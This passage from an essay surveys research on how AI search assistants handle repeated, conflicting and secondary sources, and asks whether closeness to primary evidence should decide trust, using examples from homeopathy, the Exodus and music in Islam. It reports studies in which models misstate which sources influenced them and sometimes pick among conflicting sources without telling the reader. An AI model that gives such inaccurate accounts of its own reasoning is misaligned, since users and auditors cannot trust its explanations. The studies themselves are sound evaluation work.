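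An assistant that searches for Ron Wyatt's chariot wheels is in much the same position as these models, since it receives many rewordings of one man's claim. This is probably common. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers that had passed an automatic check for correctness. The answers came from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several addresses for their main claim, but the support did not come from independent origins. The audit shows that a count of citations can badly overstate how much evidence there is, though it covers only one service and does not show that the copies changed any answers.

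### What reduces the effect of repetition

The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. A developer who adds such a line to a system prompt should therefore expect only a partial improvement.

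Training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The sources in training were newspapers and private individuals. The researchers then tested the model on governments and social media users, with a prompt that also asked it to consider credibility. When a government agency's table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. It is unclear whether the method would also work on web pages, which are less tidy than tables.

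Opposing evidence may also help. When Naphade began with one document on each side and then added more, the models changed their answers less often. Llama-3.1-70B also began to give more weight to different documents than to paraphrases, though the smaller models did not consistently do so. This is another reason for an assistant to run a second search using the other side's terms. Llama was also slightly more likely (3.5%) to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first.

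A developer could instead remove duplicates before the model reads the documents. This is easy with identical tables but harder on the web, and Schuster and colleagues warn against doing it without considering the source. Deleting one of two newspaper reprints of an agency report loses no independent evidence, but if two schools of Islamic law issue the same ruling in similar words, deleting one would misreport the range of opinion.

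### Stated and actual influence

Asking a model which sources sway it gives unreliable answers. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of match-up. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference that it showed in its behaviour, but significantly more strongly. In 38, the stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, sided with younger people when documents conflicted but rated older people as more credible when asked.

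The other two studies found similar gaps. When Wan and colleagues had models rate the credibility of passages from one to five, the ratings had little relation to which passages the models' answers agreed with. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would affect its answer most if removed, then removed each in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model's replies carry only a little information.

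Written reasoning did little to help in Naphade's tests, moving the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the test was weak because he asked the models to reason only after they had answered, so their reasoning may simply have justified those answers. A model that reasons before answering could do better.

A user who asks an assistant why it relied on one page rather than another should therefore treat the reply as a guess. To find out whether a fatwa site influenced an answer about music, an auditor has to remove the site and run the question again.

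### Telling the model how reliable a publisher is

If models give weight to source labels, better labels might lead to better answers. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), using claims that human fact-checkers had already judged true or false. They ran Google searches on 3,180 claims and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found some pages in support and others against. The resulting dataset, CONFACT, includes the false report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. An Iranian news agency had repeated the report, and the BBC carried Pogba's denial.

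The researchers took descriptions of publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and in some tests used AI-written descriptions where the site had none. They tried using this information to discard pages from unreliable publishers, to include credibility in the score that ranks passages, and to place a description of the publisher next to each passage when the model wrote its answer.

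Accuracy is a poor guide to the results. Of the 611 claims, 486 are false, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The F1 score below gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. Each figure is the best that any variant of the method achieved:

| Model | No source information | Credibility used in ranking | Descriptions used in answering |
|---|---|---|---|
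| Llama-3.1 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen-2 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Mistral | 71.5 | 70.0 | 73.9 |

Source descriptions helped most at the answering stage, but by only about one to two and a half points. Even those gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers tried eight variants with descriptions and only four without source information. The paper also mentions a ten-point gain for Llama-3.1, but that gain does not appear when the comparison is with the best method that lacked source information.

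Ranking pages by credibility lowered the scores. Ge and colleagues suggest that a reliable publisher may have nothing useful on the claim, and that a model sometimes needs a misleading page as input to identify what is wrong with it. They also suspect that reducing the description to a single number loses too much information. Discarding pages from unreliable publishers made little difference when the ratings came from experts. In a small human test, four researchers who each judged ten claims were right about half the time, with or without the descriptions.

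A blocklist of unreliable sites thus looks less useful than it sounds, even for factual claims. For homeopathy, a description of the source could at least identify a page as a remedy manufacturer's. It is less clear what a reliability rating for a jurist would measure. A description of the jurist's school and standing would help the model attribute the view correctly, but it would not make the view true or false.

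### Different disagreements call for different answers

A fact-check assumes that one side is right. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that a model first has to recognise what kind of disagreement it faces. They had trained annotators read the search results for 458 queries, about nine results each, and sort the queries into five types, each with its own expected answer:

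| Type | Queries | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer |
| Complementary information | 115 | The partial answers combined, with no suggestion of a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | A neutral account of the debate |
| Outdated information | 62 | The most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | An answer that disregards the false source |

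With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the expected kind of answer between 59.4% and 68.3% of the time. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, did worst on conflicting opinions, at 36.2%. It tended to present only one view, or to mention several but lean heavily towards one.

Having the model name the type of conflict before it wrote the answer raised that figure to 73.3%, one of the largest improvements from a simple change in any of these studies. Giving it the annotators' label raised the figure to 87.9%. On queries with no conflict, the extra step lowered the score from 78.4% to 74.7%. Models also often misidentify the type of conflict. In a separate test, the best model matched the annotators 65.3% of the time.

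The scheme handles "Is music permitted in Islam?" fairly well, because it requires the model to report who disagrees rather than pick a winner. But the conflict type depends on how the model reads its sources. "Music is forbidden" and "music is permitted" cannot both be right, so they count as conflicting opinions. "This school forbids it" and "that school permits it" are both true, so they count as complementary information, and under the scheme the answer should not present a debate. A good answer should report each school's position accurately and also say that the schools disagree.

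A more serious problem is that the third type groups questions like "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" with contradictory research findings, and requires neutrality on both. A search on homeopathy can easily return favourable and unfavourable trials. A model that classifies them as conflicting research will produce false balance while doing what Cattan and colleagues expect. The right type is probably misinformation, or at least a conflict that better evidence has settled, but the benchmark has only five examples of misinformation, so it hardly tests whether models can tell the difference.

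### Source rankings in training and evaluation

Researchers are now also building judgments about sources into the scores they use to train and compare assistants. Zhao and colleagues developed a reward model, which scores another model's outputs so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. It takes the question, the retrieved documents and the cited answer as input and applies six layers of checks.

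The first three layers concern the citations: whether the main claim has a relevant one, whether at least two sources support it, and whether the cited support "traces to at least two independent evidence roots". The fourth covers whether the sources conflict and whether the answer identifies the conflict. The fifth checks that the answer attributes any disagreement to particular sources or, if the sources agree, that it neither overstates nor understates the consensus. The sixth applies only to conflicts and checks that the answer "weighs authority, recency, and internal consistency". An answer receives the number of the first layer it fails, or a 7 if it passes them all.

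The audit of Yuanbao used an earlier version of these checks. Besides the 85 answers without independent support, 32 overlooked a conflict and 16 acknowledged one but did not attribute it properly. Only five handled a conflict well enough to pass every layer.

To train and test the scorer, the researchers rewrote answers and sometimes added documents so that every kind of failure appeared often enough. On 1,160 test cases, a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the correct score 38.3% of the time before training and 83.9% afterwards. The researchers then used its scores as a reward to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from fixed search results. Across 512 questions, that model's average score from an independent AI judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The reward can therefore change how a model uses sources, so the wording of the criteria matters. It does not measure whether an answer is true,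 and the researchers present it as a complement to tests of correctness.

Suppose an assistant trained this way answers the question about music by citing two fatwas against it and one in favour. If both prohibitions rely on the same hadith, they count as one independent source for what Muhammad said, but as two for the claim that two jurists forbid music. The scorer therefore has to identify which claim the answer makes. The attribution check suits this question well.

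The sixth check is a poor fit for doctrinal questions. The schools disagree about authority itself, but this system attaches an authority level to each retrieved document, so someone or something has already ranked the jurists before the model begins. Recency works for a count of countries or a drug's approval status, but a fatwa from last year does not replace a medieval ruling in the same way, and many believers would give the older one more weight. Internal consistency is a fair test of any text, but both sides can pass it. Applied literally, the check could penalise an answer that accurately reports the dispute without settling it. A scorer for doctrinal questions would do better to stop after attribution unless the user has asked for a particular school's view.

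Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, rank sources more explicitly, though for business research. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, each with 64 questions about companies or similar entities, and every reference answer comes with sources labelled by tier:

- **T1:** "primary filings, official disclosures, and final regulatory rules"
- **T2:** research with a published method, and formal statistical or industry datasets
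- **T3:** reputable media and analysts' reports from investment firms
- **T4:** informal or unverified sources

The reference answers rely on T1 and T2 sources where possible. Xie and colleagues describe the tiers as a record of where those answers came from, rather than a measure of quality. The tiers are not used to grade an assistant's citations, but they do affect which answers count as correct. If no authoritative source discloses a figure, the right answer is "not available", and a precise number scores zero. In one case, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog and scored zero, while Claude Opus 4.7 said the figure was unavailable and received full marks.

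The best system, GPT-5.5, scored only 33.4%, but failure to find an available source explained just 12–14% of the 500 errors that annotators examined. Another 14–18% fell under "silent source choice", which appears to mean that the model picked one of several conflicting sources without telling the reader. This would be among the worst errors an assistant could make on a question about music in Islam.

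The tiers suit companies because a company is the accepted authority on its own accounts, and the law requires many companies to publish them. The Catholic Church is fairly similar, since its official catechism could serve as a T1 source for its teaching. Islam has no body that speaks for all Muslims. A fatwa might qualify as T1 for its author's position, but a historian's survey of the schools would rank lower even when the user wants the range of opinion. If the assistant looked for one official position and found none, the benchmark's rule would lead it to answer "not available", which is accurate but leaves out the disagreement the user needs to know about.

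## Does ranking by closeness to primary evidence make sense?

Evidence tiers that put original filings at the top apply the closeness rule, under which sources nearer the primary evidence get more weight. The argument for the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Retelling can distort a report.
2. Retelling adds no information.
3. The reader can interpret the original as well as the intermediary can.
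4. So the source nearest the evidence deserves the most weight.

There is strong evidence that retelling distorts the original. But the conclusion also depends on the claims about information and interpretation, which often don't hold for contested questions.

### How much retelling distorts

Even professionals writing for other professionals misreport their sources fairly often. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical writing against the works cited. A "quotation" here is any claim that an author credits to a source, word for word or not. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One of the milder errors turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into "42 patients". The rate has not improved since the 1980s.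 The 16.9% includes claims cited to an intermediate work, such as a review article, because many researchers count that as an error in itself, so the 8.0% is a better measure of distortion. Rates varied a lot between studies.

Language models distort in a more regular way. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented 195-word news article about library renovations through chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous version and was told to share the important parts with the next AI. Of the 26 tracked details, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, and quotations and percentages lasted little longer.

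Few web pages are 100 retellings away from their original source, and a model told to pass on the important parts will shorten a text. But the early losses matter, because an assistant's answer is itself a retelling, even when its sources are close to the evidence. In another of the experiments, the text set out three views on data privacy, and an average of only 0.91 views survived the chain. A similar loss in an answer about music in Islam could remove the view of a whole school of law. The chains also made very tentative and very confident texts moderately confident, so a reader of the final versions could no longer tell weak claims from strong ones. Human readers still rated the retold texts as more credible and more polished.

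Translation adds to the problem for religious texts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate texts back and forth between languages and found that distortion built up, with the amount depending on the languages.

A simple model shows how such errors accumulate. Suppose the original report answers a yes-or-no question correctly, and each retelling flips the answer with probability *e*. A report that is right with probability *p* before a retelling is right afterwards with probability *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, where the second term covers a flip that happens to undo an earlier one. Over *n* retellings this gives:

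accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*n*) / 2

With *e* = 0.1, accuracy is 0.90 after one retelling, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three. As the chain gets longer, accuracy approaches 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

The formula supports the closeness rule for two links in the same chain, since the earlier link is more accurate for any *e* between 0 and 0.5. It does not support comparing links in different chains by counting steps. After ten retellings with a 1% chance of error each, a report is right 90.9% of the time, compared with 90% after a single retelling with a 10% chance of error. The formula also assumes that the original was right, which is often what the parties dispute. Real errors are also less random than these flips, because if every reteller drops the hedge from a tentative finding, later errors will not restore it.

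### When a later source contains more

The premise that retelling adds no information has a mathematical counterpart, the data processing inequality. Let X be the fact in question, Y a source that bears on it, and Z a later source based on Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A summary based only on a trial report can't contain more information about whether the remedy works than the report does.

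*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, states that the result holds "in the absence of additional information sources". A news site that rewrites a press release meets that condition, but most secondary sources worth reading don't, because they draw on additional information. A historian compares several archives, and a good reporter calls someone who disagrees with the press release. A systematic review draws on every relevant trial its authors can find, and sometimes on more than the published reports. Baethge and Jergas, for example, emailed study authors when data were unclear or missing.

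Suppose five independent clinical studies each have a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The majority will be right 83.7% of the time. If a review reports the opposite of the majority's answer 5% of the time, it is right with probability 0.837 × 0.95 + 0.163 × 0.05, or 80.3%. The review is more accurate than any single study, even though it is one step further from the patients. It would have to misreport the majority about 20% of the time to be only as accurate as a single study.

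These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the five studies are really one study published five times, the majority is right only 70% of the time and the review 68%, so the reader should go to the original. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) describes earlier work on automatic fact-finding that ran into this "copying problem", in which counting votes fails because apparently separate sites have copied one another. Ron Wyatt's chariot wheels are an example. Pooling also makes things worse if weak methods leave each study with only a 40% chance of being right, because the majority is then right only about 32% of the time. This is why a competent reviewer of homeopathy trials judges their methods instead of just counting the positive results.

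A defender of the closeness rule could reply that the reader should open all five studies. If the reviewers used nothing else, the reader then has all the information in their review, and the inequality applies again. That reply is correct in theory, but it relies entirely on the reader's ability to do the reviewers' job.

### Whether the reader can interpret the original

The inequality concerns what an ideal reader with unlimited time could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of information theory for readers with limited computing power and shows that processing can create usable information for them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, with mathematics as an example. Axioms already determine their theorems, but mathematicians still learn something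 by deriving them. Both papers are about how machines learn from data, not whom to believe, but the same point applies to a reader with the raw results of 40 trials, who would usually learn more from a competent analysis of them.

AI models may not be much better placed than that reader. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews and tested whether they reached the same conclusions as the clinical experts. The models did not do so reliably. Larger models were not consistently better, and extra training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy. Those models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones probably do better. But the test supplied the right studies, whereas an assistant has to find them and may open only a few.

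Sometimes the best source is one that lies between a news article and the primary evidence. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke) discusses a 2023 column in which Bret Stephens of the New York Times argued that mask mandates had done nothing during the pandemic. The column relied on a review by Cochrane, a nonprofit that publishes systematic reviews, but the review was inconclusive about whether encouraging people to wear masks worked. A reader who checked the review would have caught the mistake, while one who went straight to the trials would have had to weigh them all without help and could easily have made a different mistake.

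### How scholars treat closeness

In medicine, writers of treatment guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and loses marks for flawed methods, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that some studies went unpublished, and "indirectness". Indirectness means a mismatch between the studies and the question, such as relying on trials in adults to decide how to treat children. GRADE does not consider how many times a finding has been retold. When Baethge and Jergas tentatively applied GRADE to the error rate they reported, they noted some inconsistency between studies but no indirectness, and rated the certainty moderate to high.

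Medical reviewers follow the closeness rule in their own work. They read the original studies so that doctors who are short of time don't have to. Baethge and Jergas, for example, had at least two people read each candidate study in full and two people extract the data independently.

Wikipedia's policy against original research gives even more weight to secondary sources. Editors are expected to base articles mainly on reliable ones. They may use a primary source for plain facts that any educated person could check against the text, but they may not add their own interpretation of it. This makes sense for a site whose editors are mostly anonymous and cannot prove their expertise. An assistant is in a similar position, because its users can't easily tell whether it understood a trial report. They can much more easily compare its answer with a review's stated conclusion.

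Historians are more sympathetic to the closeness rule because they value archives and first-hand testimony, but they don't believe a witness just for having been there. They ask who wrote a document, for whom and why. Schlichtkrull, citing a handbook by the historians Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, describes the task as choosing reliable sources, reading them reliably and combining them into a reliable narrative. Closeness helps in choosing sources, but a letter from an eyewitness with a grudge may be less useful than a later account by someone who compared several letters.

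Textual critics, who reconstruct old works from handwritten copies, face an unusually pure form of the problem of retelling. One of their maxims is *recentiores non deteriores*, which means that later manuscripts are not necessarily worse. The University of Helsinki's reference entry *Recentiores non deteriores* credits the 18th-century New Testament scholar Johann Salomo Semler with the underlying distinction between a manuscript's age and the age of its wording. A copy from 1450 may have been made directly from an excellent manuscript of the year 900, now lost, while a copy from 1200 may be the tenth in a series of careless copies. The *Dialogus* of the medieval writer Petrus Alfonsi survives in more than 80 manuscripts, and two of the best are several centuries younger than the oldest.

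This maxim doesn't refute the closeness rule if closeness means the number of copyings. It does show that age is a poor measure of closeness, which matters for assistants because a web page usually carries a date but seldom a full account of where its claims came from. (Hadith scholars, whose reports traditionally name each transmitter, have more to work with, and they judge the transmitters' reliability as well as the length of the chain.)

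Textual critics also have a rule for discarding copies, and it closely resembles the condition of the data processing inequality. An editor can ignore a manuscript that only copies another surviving one. But the University of Helsinki's *Eliminatio codicum descriptorum* explains that the editor should first show that the later copyist was guessing wherever the two differ. If the later manuscript has a wording nobody could have guessed, it must have had another source, and the editor should keep it.

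An assistant could apply roughly the same test to web pages. A page that only rewords an earlier one provides no extra evidence, but one that adds an interview or a document may have drawn on a new source. Web authors also invent details, so the assistant would need to check the addition.

### Asking others about a source

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared people who examined a source closely with people who looked up what others said about it. They watched 10 history professors, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. One task used articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body and had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

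All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. Most historians never looked into the organisation behind the College's site, and were often misled by its official name and scientific appearance. Seven of the ten historians commented on its list of references, which mostly named real journals but did not reveal the group's agenda. The fact-checkers left the page after an average of 32 seconds to find out who had published it. One read the College's Wikipedia entry and then returned to the article, where he now recognised "no group should be singled out" as an argument against programmes that protect gay students. Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs beside the first one.

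In another task the participants evaluated minimumwage.com, a site that belonged to a supposedly nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels ran both. All ten fact-checkers identified the firm, compared with six historians and 40% of the students. The historians who succeeded took nearly twice as long as the fact-checkers.

Ranking by closeness works poorly here. A website's own "About" page is the closest source on who runs it, but the owners may have good reason to hide the answer. Still, the fact-checkers did not reject first-hand evidence. One used SourceWatch, a site that profiles lobbying groups, to find the testimony of a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of an office. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) includes tracing claims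 to primary sources in its definition of lateral reading. Secondary sources can help a reader decide which primary source to trust.

The study was small, and its tasks suited fact-checkers, who deal with disguised websites in their work. *Internet or Archive?*, a later study by McGrew, gave the same three kinds of participants a contentious historical claim to research online and found successful approaches among both fact-checkers and historians. The historians' habits may therefore be more useful on a question like the Exodus than they were on the College's website.

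Models can already do parts of this work. In 2024 TREC, a long-running series of search technology tests, asked teams to build systems that wrote the questions a careful reader should ask about a news article. Human assessors graded the questions from −1 to 4. A 2 meant the answer would make readers more confident in their judgment, and a 3 meant it would be critical. The best of 19 entries, which used GPT-4o, averaged 2.8. For the 2025 round, assessors listed what a reader should know about each of 30 articles. For a piece in The Verge about a lawsuit against Apple, they put "What is The Verge?" in the most important category, with answers covering its owner and its record on fact-checks.

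Schlichtkrull tried to automate that kind of answer. His "media background checks" are short descriptions of a publisher's ownership, funding, leanings and record of accuracy. He collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check, the ratings site that Ge and colleagues also used, and tested whether models could write their own. The best version ran seven preset Google searches on each publisher and had GPT-3.5 add the findings to a draft one by one. It recovered only 26.1% of the facts in the human-written checks, compared with 22.7% when the model wrote without searching.

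Readers preferred answers that used even these incomplete checks. Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer contested questions from a single web page, with and without a background check on the publisher, and asked 11 researchers to compare the results. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. They also rated the answers with checks less misleading, at 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for those without. But people may prefer an answer because it sounds careful, and Ge and colleagues found that publisher descriptions improved correctness only slightly.

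A background check is also a secondary source, with the usual risks. Schlichtkrull's example is Natural News, an American site that promotes pseudoscience. The human-written check attributed its funding to online advertising, while the model's version attributed it to sales of health supplements. To settle which is right, a reader would have to investigate whoever produced each check, and then the sources used in that investigation. Schlichtkrull admits that this regress has no natural end and that a background check can help only users who already trust some sources. Most users probably share enough trusted sources to judge news sites. They may not share enough to judge jurists, since a conservative seminary and a secular history department would write very different background checks on the same scholar.

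### Narrower versions of the rule

A defender of the closeness rule can concede all this and still keep a more modest version. The most cautious version uses closeness as a tie-breaker. If two sources are about equally credible and one merely repeats the other, the assistant should prefer the earlier one. The retelling formula supports this, as does the textual critics' practice of discarding copies. The tie-breaker would have sent readers of the mask column to the Cochrane review. But it gives no guidance when two sources draw on different evidence. The assistant must also first recognise that one page depends on another, which can be hard when the later page does not credit the earlier one.

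Closeness is also a good rule for establishing what someone said. The best evidence that a jurist forbade music is the text of the ruling, because a paraphrase may drop a condition or an exception. Pooling sources doesn't help here, since five summaries of a fatwa contain nothing about its wording that the fatwa lacks. An expert may still have to explain an old or technical text, so the premise about interpretation needs care even here, but the reader can compare the explanation with the original words.

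Mochizuki and Noguchi take a similar view of politics. They think assistants should cite more primary sources when a user asks where a party stands, but they also warn that organisations may present only their good side, and that a question about a product, for example, calls for outside reviews as well as the maker's website. Citing the party itself may have another benefit. They measured how closely the sentences in each answer resembled the cited pages. For GPT-5's answers on Japanese parties, the parties' own sites supplied 42.1% of the citations with the weakest resemblance and 89.2% of those with the strongest. The model may have distorted those pages less, or the pages may already state positions in the plain terms an answer would use. Claude's answers on American parties did not show the same pattern.

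A defender can also treat the rule as a way to let readers trace any claim back to the evidence. Baethge and Jergas explain why many researchers object to citing a review for a finding from an original study. Readers who look up the review won't find the claim in its original form, the review's authors get credit for other people's work, and such citations are often wrong.

An assistant can require traceability without having to believe the source closest to the primary evidence. A systematic review that lists its trials is traceable, while an anonymous summary with no references is not, even if it is right. But if an assistant reads only the review and then links to one of the trials, it misrepresents where it got the claim. It should cite the review and name the trial that the review relied on.

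### Homeopathy and the Exodus

The full closeness rule ranks sources poorly on the question of whether homeopathy works. It would rank a homeopath's casebook above any trial (see the background section), and a single trial above a review that compares all the trials.

The tie-breaker is sound but limited, since it only means preferring a review to a news story about that review. Traceability is more useful. When a manufacturer describes a remedy as clinically proven, an assistant that looks for the evidence may find one small trial, or nothing. Closeness to what someone said matters only if the user asks what homeopaths believe. In that case, the *Organon* of Samuel Hahnemann, who founded homeopathy, is a better source than a critic's summary of it.

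It is hard even to say which source the rule would rank first on the question of whether the Exodus happened. The Book of Exodus is the main early account, but most scholars think it reached its present form centuries after any event it might be based on. It therefore comes after an unknown number of retellings, with an unknown error rate, so the retelling formula can't be used to judge it. Some objects are much closer in time to the supposed events. The Merneptah Stele, an Egyptian inscription from about 1208 BCE, contains the earliest widely accepted mention of Israel outside the Bible. But it does not mention an exodus, and most people would need an Egyptologist to explain what that implies.

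Much of the case also rests on what archaeologists have not found. No single inscription or excavation can show that the Egyptian records and the Sinai desert lack traces of a mass departure. Showing this requires a survey of many sites and documents, which is a secondary source. An assistant that used only primary sources would have to leave out one of the most important findings on the question or attempt the survey itself.

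Ron Wyatt is an even harder case for the full rule. He said he had seen the chariot wheels himself, so a strict ranking would put his word above that of every archaeologist who doubts him. The tie-breaker works better because it reduces the many pages about the wheels to one man's testimony. The assistant then applies traceability by asking whether anyone else has examined the wheels, and lateral reading by asking what specialists think of Wyatt.

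The Book of Exodus is still the best source for its own contents. It puts the number who left Egypt at about 600,000 men on foot, besides children, and an assistant should take that figure from the text. The figure also matters for the historical question, because archaeologists would expect a departure on that scale to have left traces.

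## What counts as a primary source on a religious question

"Is music allowed in Islam?" looks like one question, but people who ask it may want to know at least five different things. Each has its own primary sources, and the same is true of questions about the Exodus:

| What the user may mean | Music in Islam | The Exodus |
|---|---|---|
| What does the text say? | The Qur'an and the hadith collections | The Book of Exodus |
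| What does a community teach? | A school's legal manuals and its jurists' fatwas | Rabbinic commentaries and the Haggadah, the text for the Passover meal |
| What do believers do? | Surveys, fieldwork and recordings | Surveys and first-hand accounts of Passover meals |
| What happened? | The earliest reports about Muhammad, once someone has tested them | Egyptian inscriptions, excavation records and the biblical text as a late witness |
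| Is the teaching true? | None that all parties accept | None that all parties accept |

A good source for one version of a religious question can mislead on another. Someone who had read only the Book of Exodus would expect Moses to feature prominently in the Passover meal, but the traditional Haggadah hardly mentions him. It tells the people at the table to regard themselves as having left Egypt. Many Muslims listen to music, and some Sufi orders use it in worship, but neither fact shows how a Hanafi jurist would rule on it.

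Even the first version of the question has no simple answer when it comes to music. The Qur'an does not mention music by name. It condemns people who trade in "idle talk" (31:6), which some early Muslims took to mean singing. In al-Bukhari's hadith collection, the one Sunnis respect most, Muhammad condemns people who will treat wine, silk and musical instruments as lawful. In another report in that collection, he lets two girls sing in his house on a festival day.

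Archaeology can count against the claim that a vast crowd crossed the Sinai, but no inscription could show that God led them. On whether God did, an assistant can report the arguments of believers and critics, but it should not present a verse or an excavation as settling the question.

### Disputes about which source comes first

Believers also disagree about which source has the most authority. Most Protestants give the Bible the highest authority and judge creeds and church teaching against it. Catholics hold that scripture and tradition together carry revelation, and that the pope and bishops have the authority to interpret both. A Protestant treats the Catholic catechism as a secondary source on what God has revealed, while a Catholic gives it much more weight.

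Catholic and Protestant Bibles contain different books. The Second Book of Maccabees describes an offering for the sins of dead soldiers, and Catholics cite it in support of praying for the dead. Protestants leave the book out of their canon, though some print it separately. An assistant that looks up "what the Bible says about praying for the dead" may therefore find the main passage or miss it, depending on the edition it opens.

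Alexander Campbell, a 19th-century American preacher, tried to read the scriptures without any tradition, "as though no one had read them before me". A reader who learned this method from Campbell would already have a predecessor, and East, in *Read together or die alone*, asks whether anyone can follow Campbell's example and still read that way.

In Islam, someone who follows one of the four Sunni schools of law normally accepts the school's ruling, because generations of jurists have already compared the relevant verses and hadith. Salafis, among others, want Muslims to go back to the Qur'an and hadith directly and to drop a school's ruling when a sound hadith contradicts it. The argument is older than the schools. The historian Joshua Little explains in *A Summary of Early Sunni Hadith Criticism* (2022) that early jurists in Medina and Kufa judged hadith by local practice and consensus,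 an approach that hadith collectors detested. The Medinans thought that the habits of a whole city, inherited from people who had lived alongside Muhammad, were better evidence than one man's report, so they and the collectors could both claim to be closer to the original.

Judaism has a similar split. Exodus 35:3 forbids kindling a fire on the Sabbath. Rabbinic Jews follow the rabbis' requirement to light candles before the Sabbath starts and let them burn. Karaite Jews reject the authority of the rabbis' oral law, and many traditionally understood the verse to forbid any burning flame, so they spent the evening in the dark.

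### Whether "go to the text" takes sides

An instruction to start with the primary text ranks sources roughly as Karaites, Salafis and Baptists would, and puts the authorities that rabbinic Jews, Hanafis and Catholics rely on second. It sounds neutral because all these groups revere their primary texts, but they disagree about whether a reader can understand those texts without help.

Rabbinic Jews and Karaites both accept Exodus 35:3, but only Rabbinic Jews accept the Talmud. One could argue that an assistant should therefore start with the verse. That works for quoting it, but users usually want to know what the verse requires. An assistant that answers without consulting the commentators is interpreting the verse by the Karaites' method, with less training than most Karaites have.

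The opposite rule, preferring official teaching, would also favor some traditions over others. It would work well for the Catholic Church, which has a central authority, and badly for Baptists, whose congregations govern themselves.

The assistant can report how each tradition ranks its sources. On a question about fire on the Sabbath, it can quote the verse, give the rabbinic ruling and cite the Talmud as its authority, then give the Karaite reading and explain why Karaites don't accept the Talmud. Some specialised systems already do something similar. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant whose inheritance calculator returns separate Hanafi and majority results when the schools differ.

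This approach still requires someone to decide which groups to include and who speaks for each, as does xAI's instruction to represent all parties. Members of each tradition also disagree among themselves, so "Catholics believe" can mean what the Church teaches or what most Catholics think, and the two sometimes differ.

It also works only for questions about what a religion teaches. If a user asks whether the Exodus happened, an assistant can add that some believers give the biblical account more weight than archaeology, but their view does not change the evidence from Egypt.

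### How hadith critics test a report

Hadith scholars have ranked reports by provenance for more than a thousand years, and their system is far more detailed than the source rankings in current AI benchmarks. A hadith consists of a text and an *isnad*, the chain of people who passed it on. *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, published by Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, describes three steps in testing a hadith.

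Hadith critics first asked for a report's chain of transmitters, and they did not consider a report without one. According to one early account, Muslims began asking for sources during a civil war, probably that of 680–692, when rival groups were falsely attributing statements to Muhammad.

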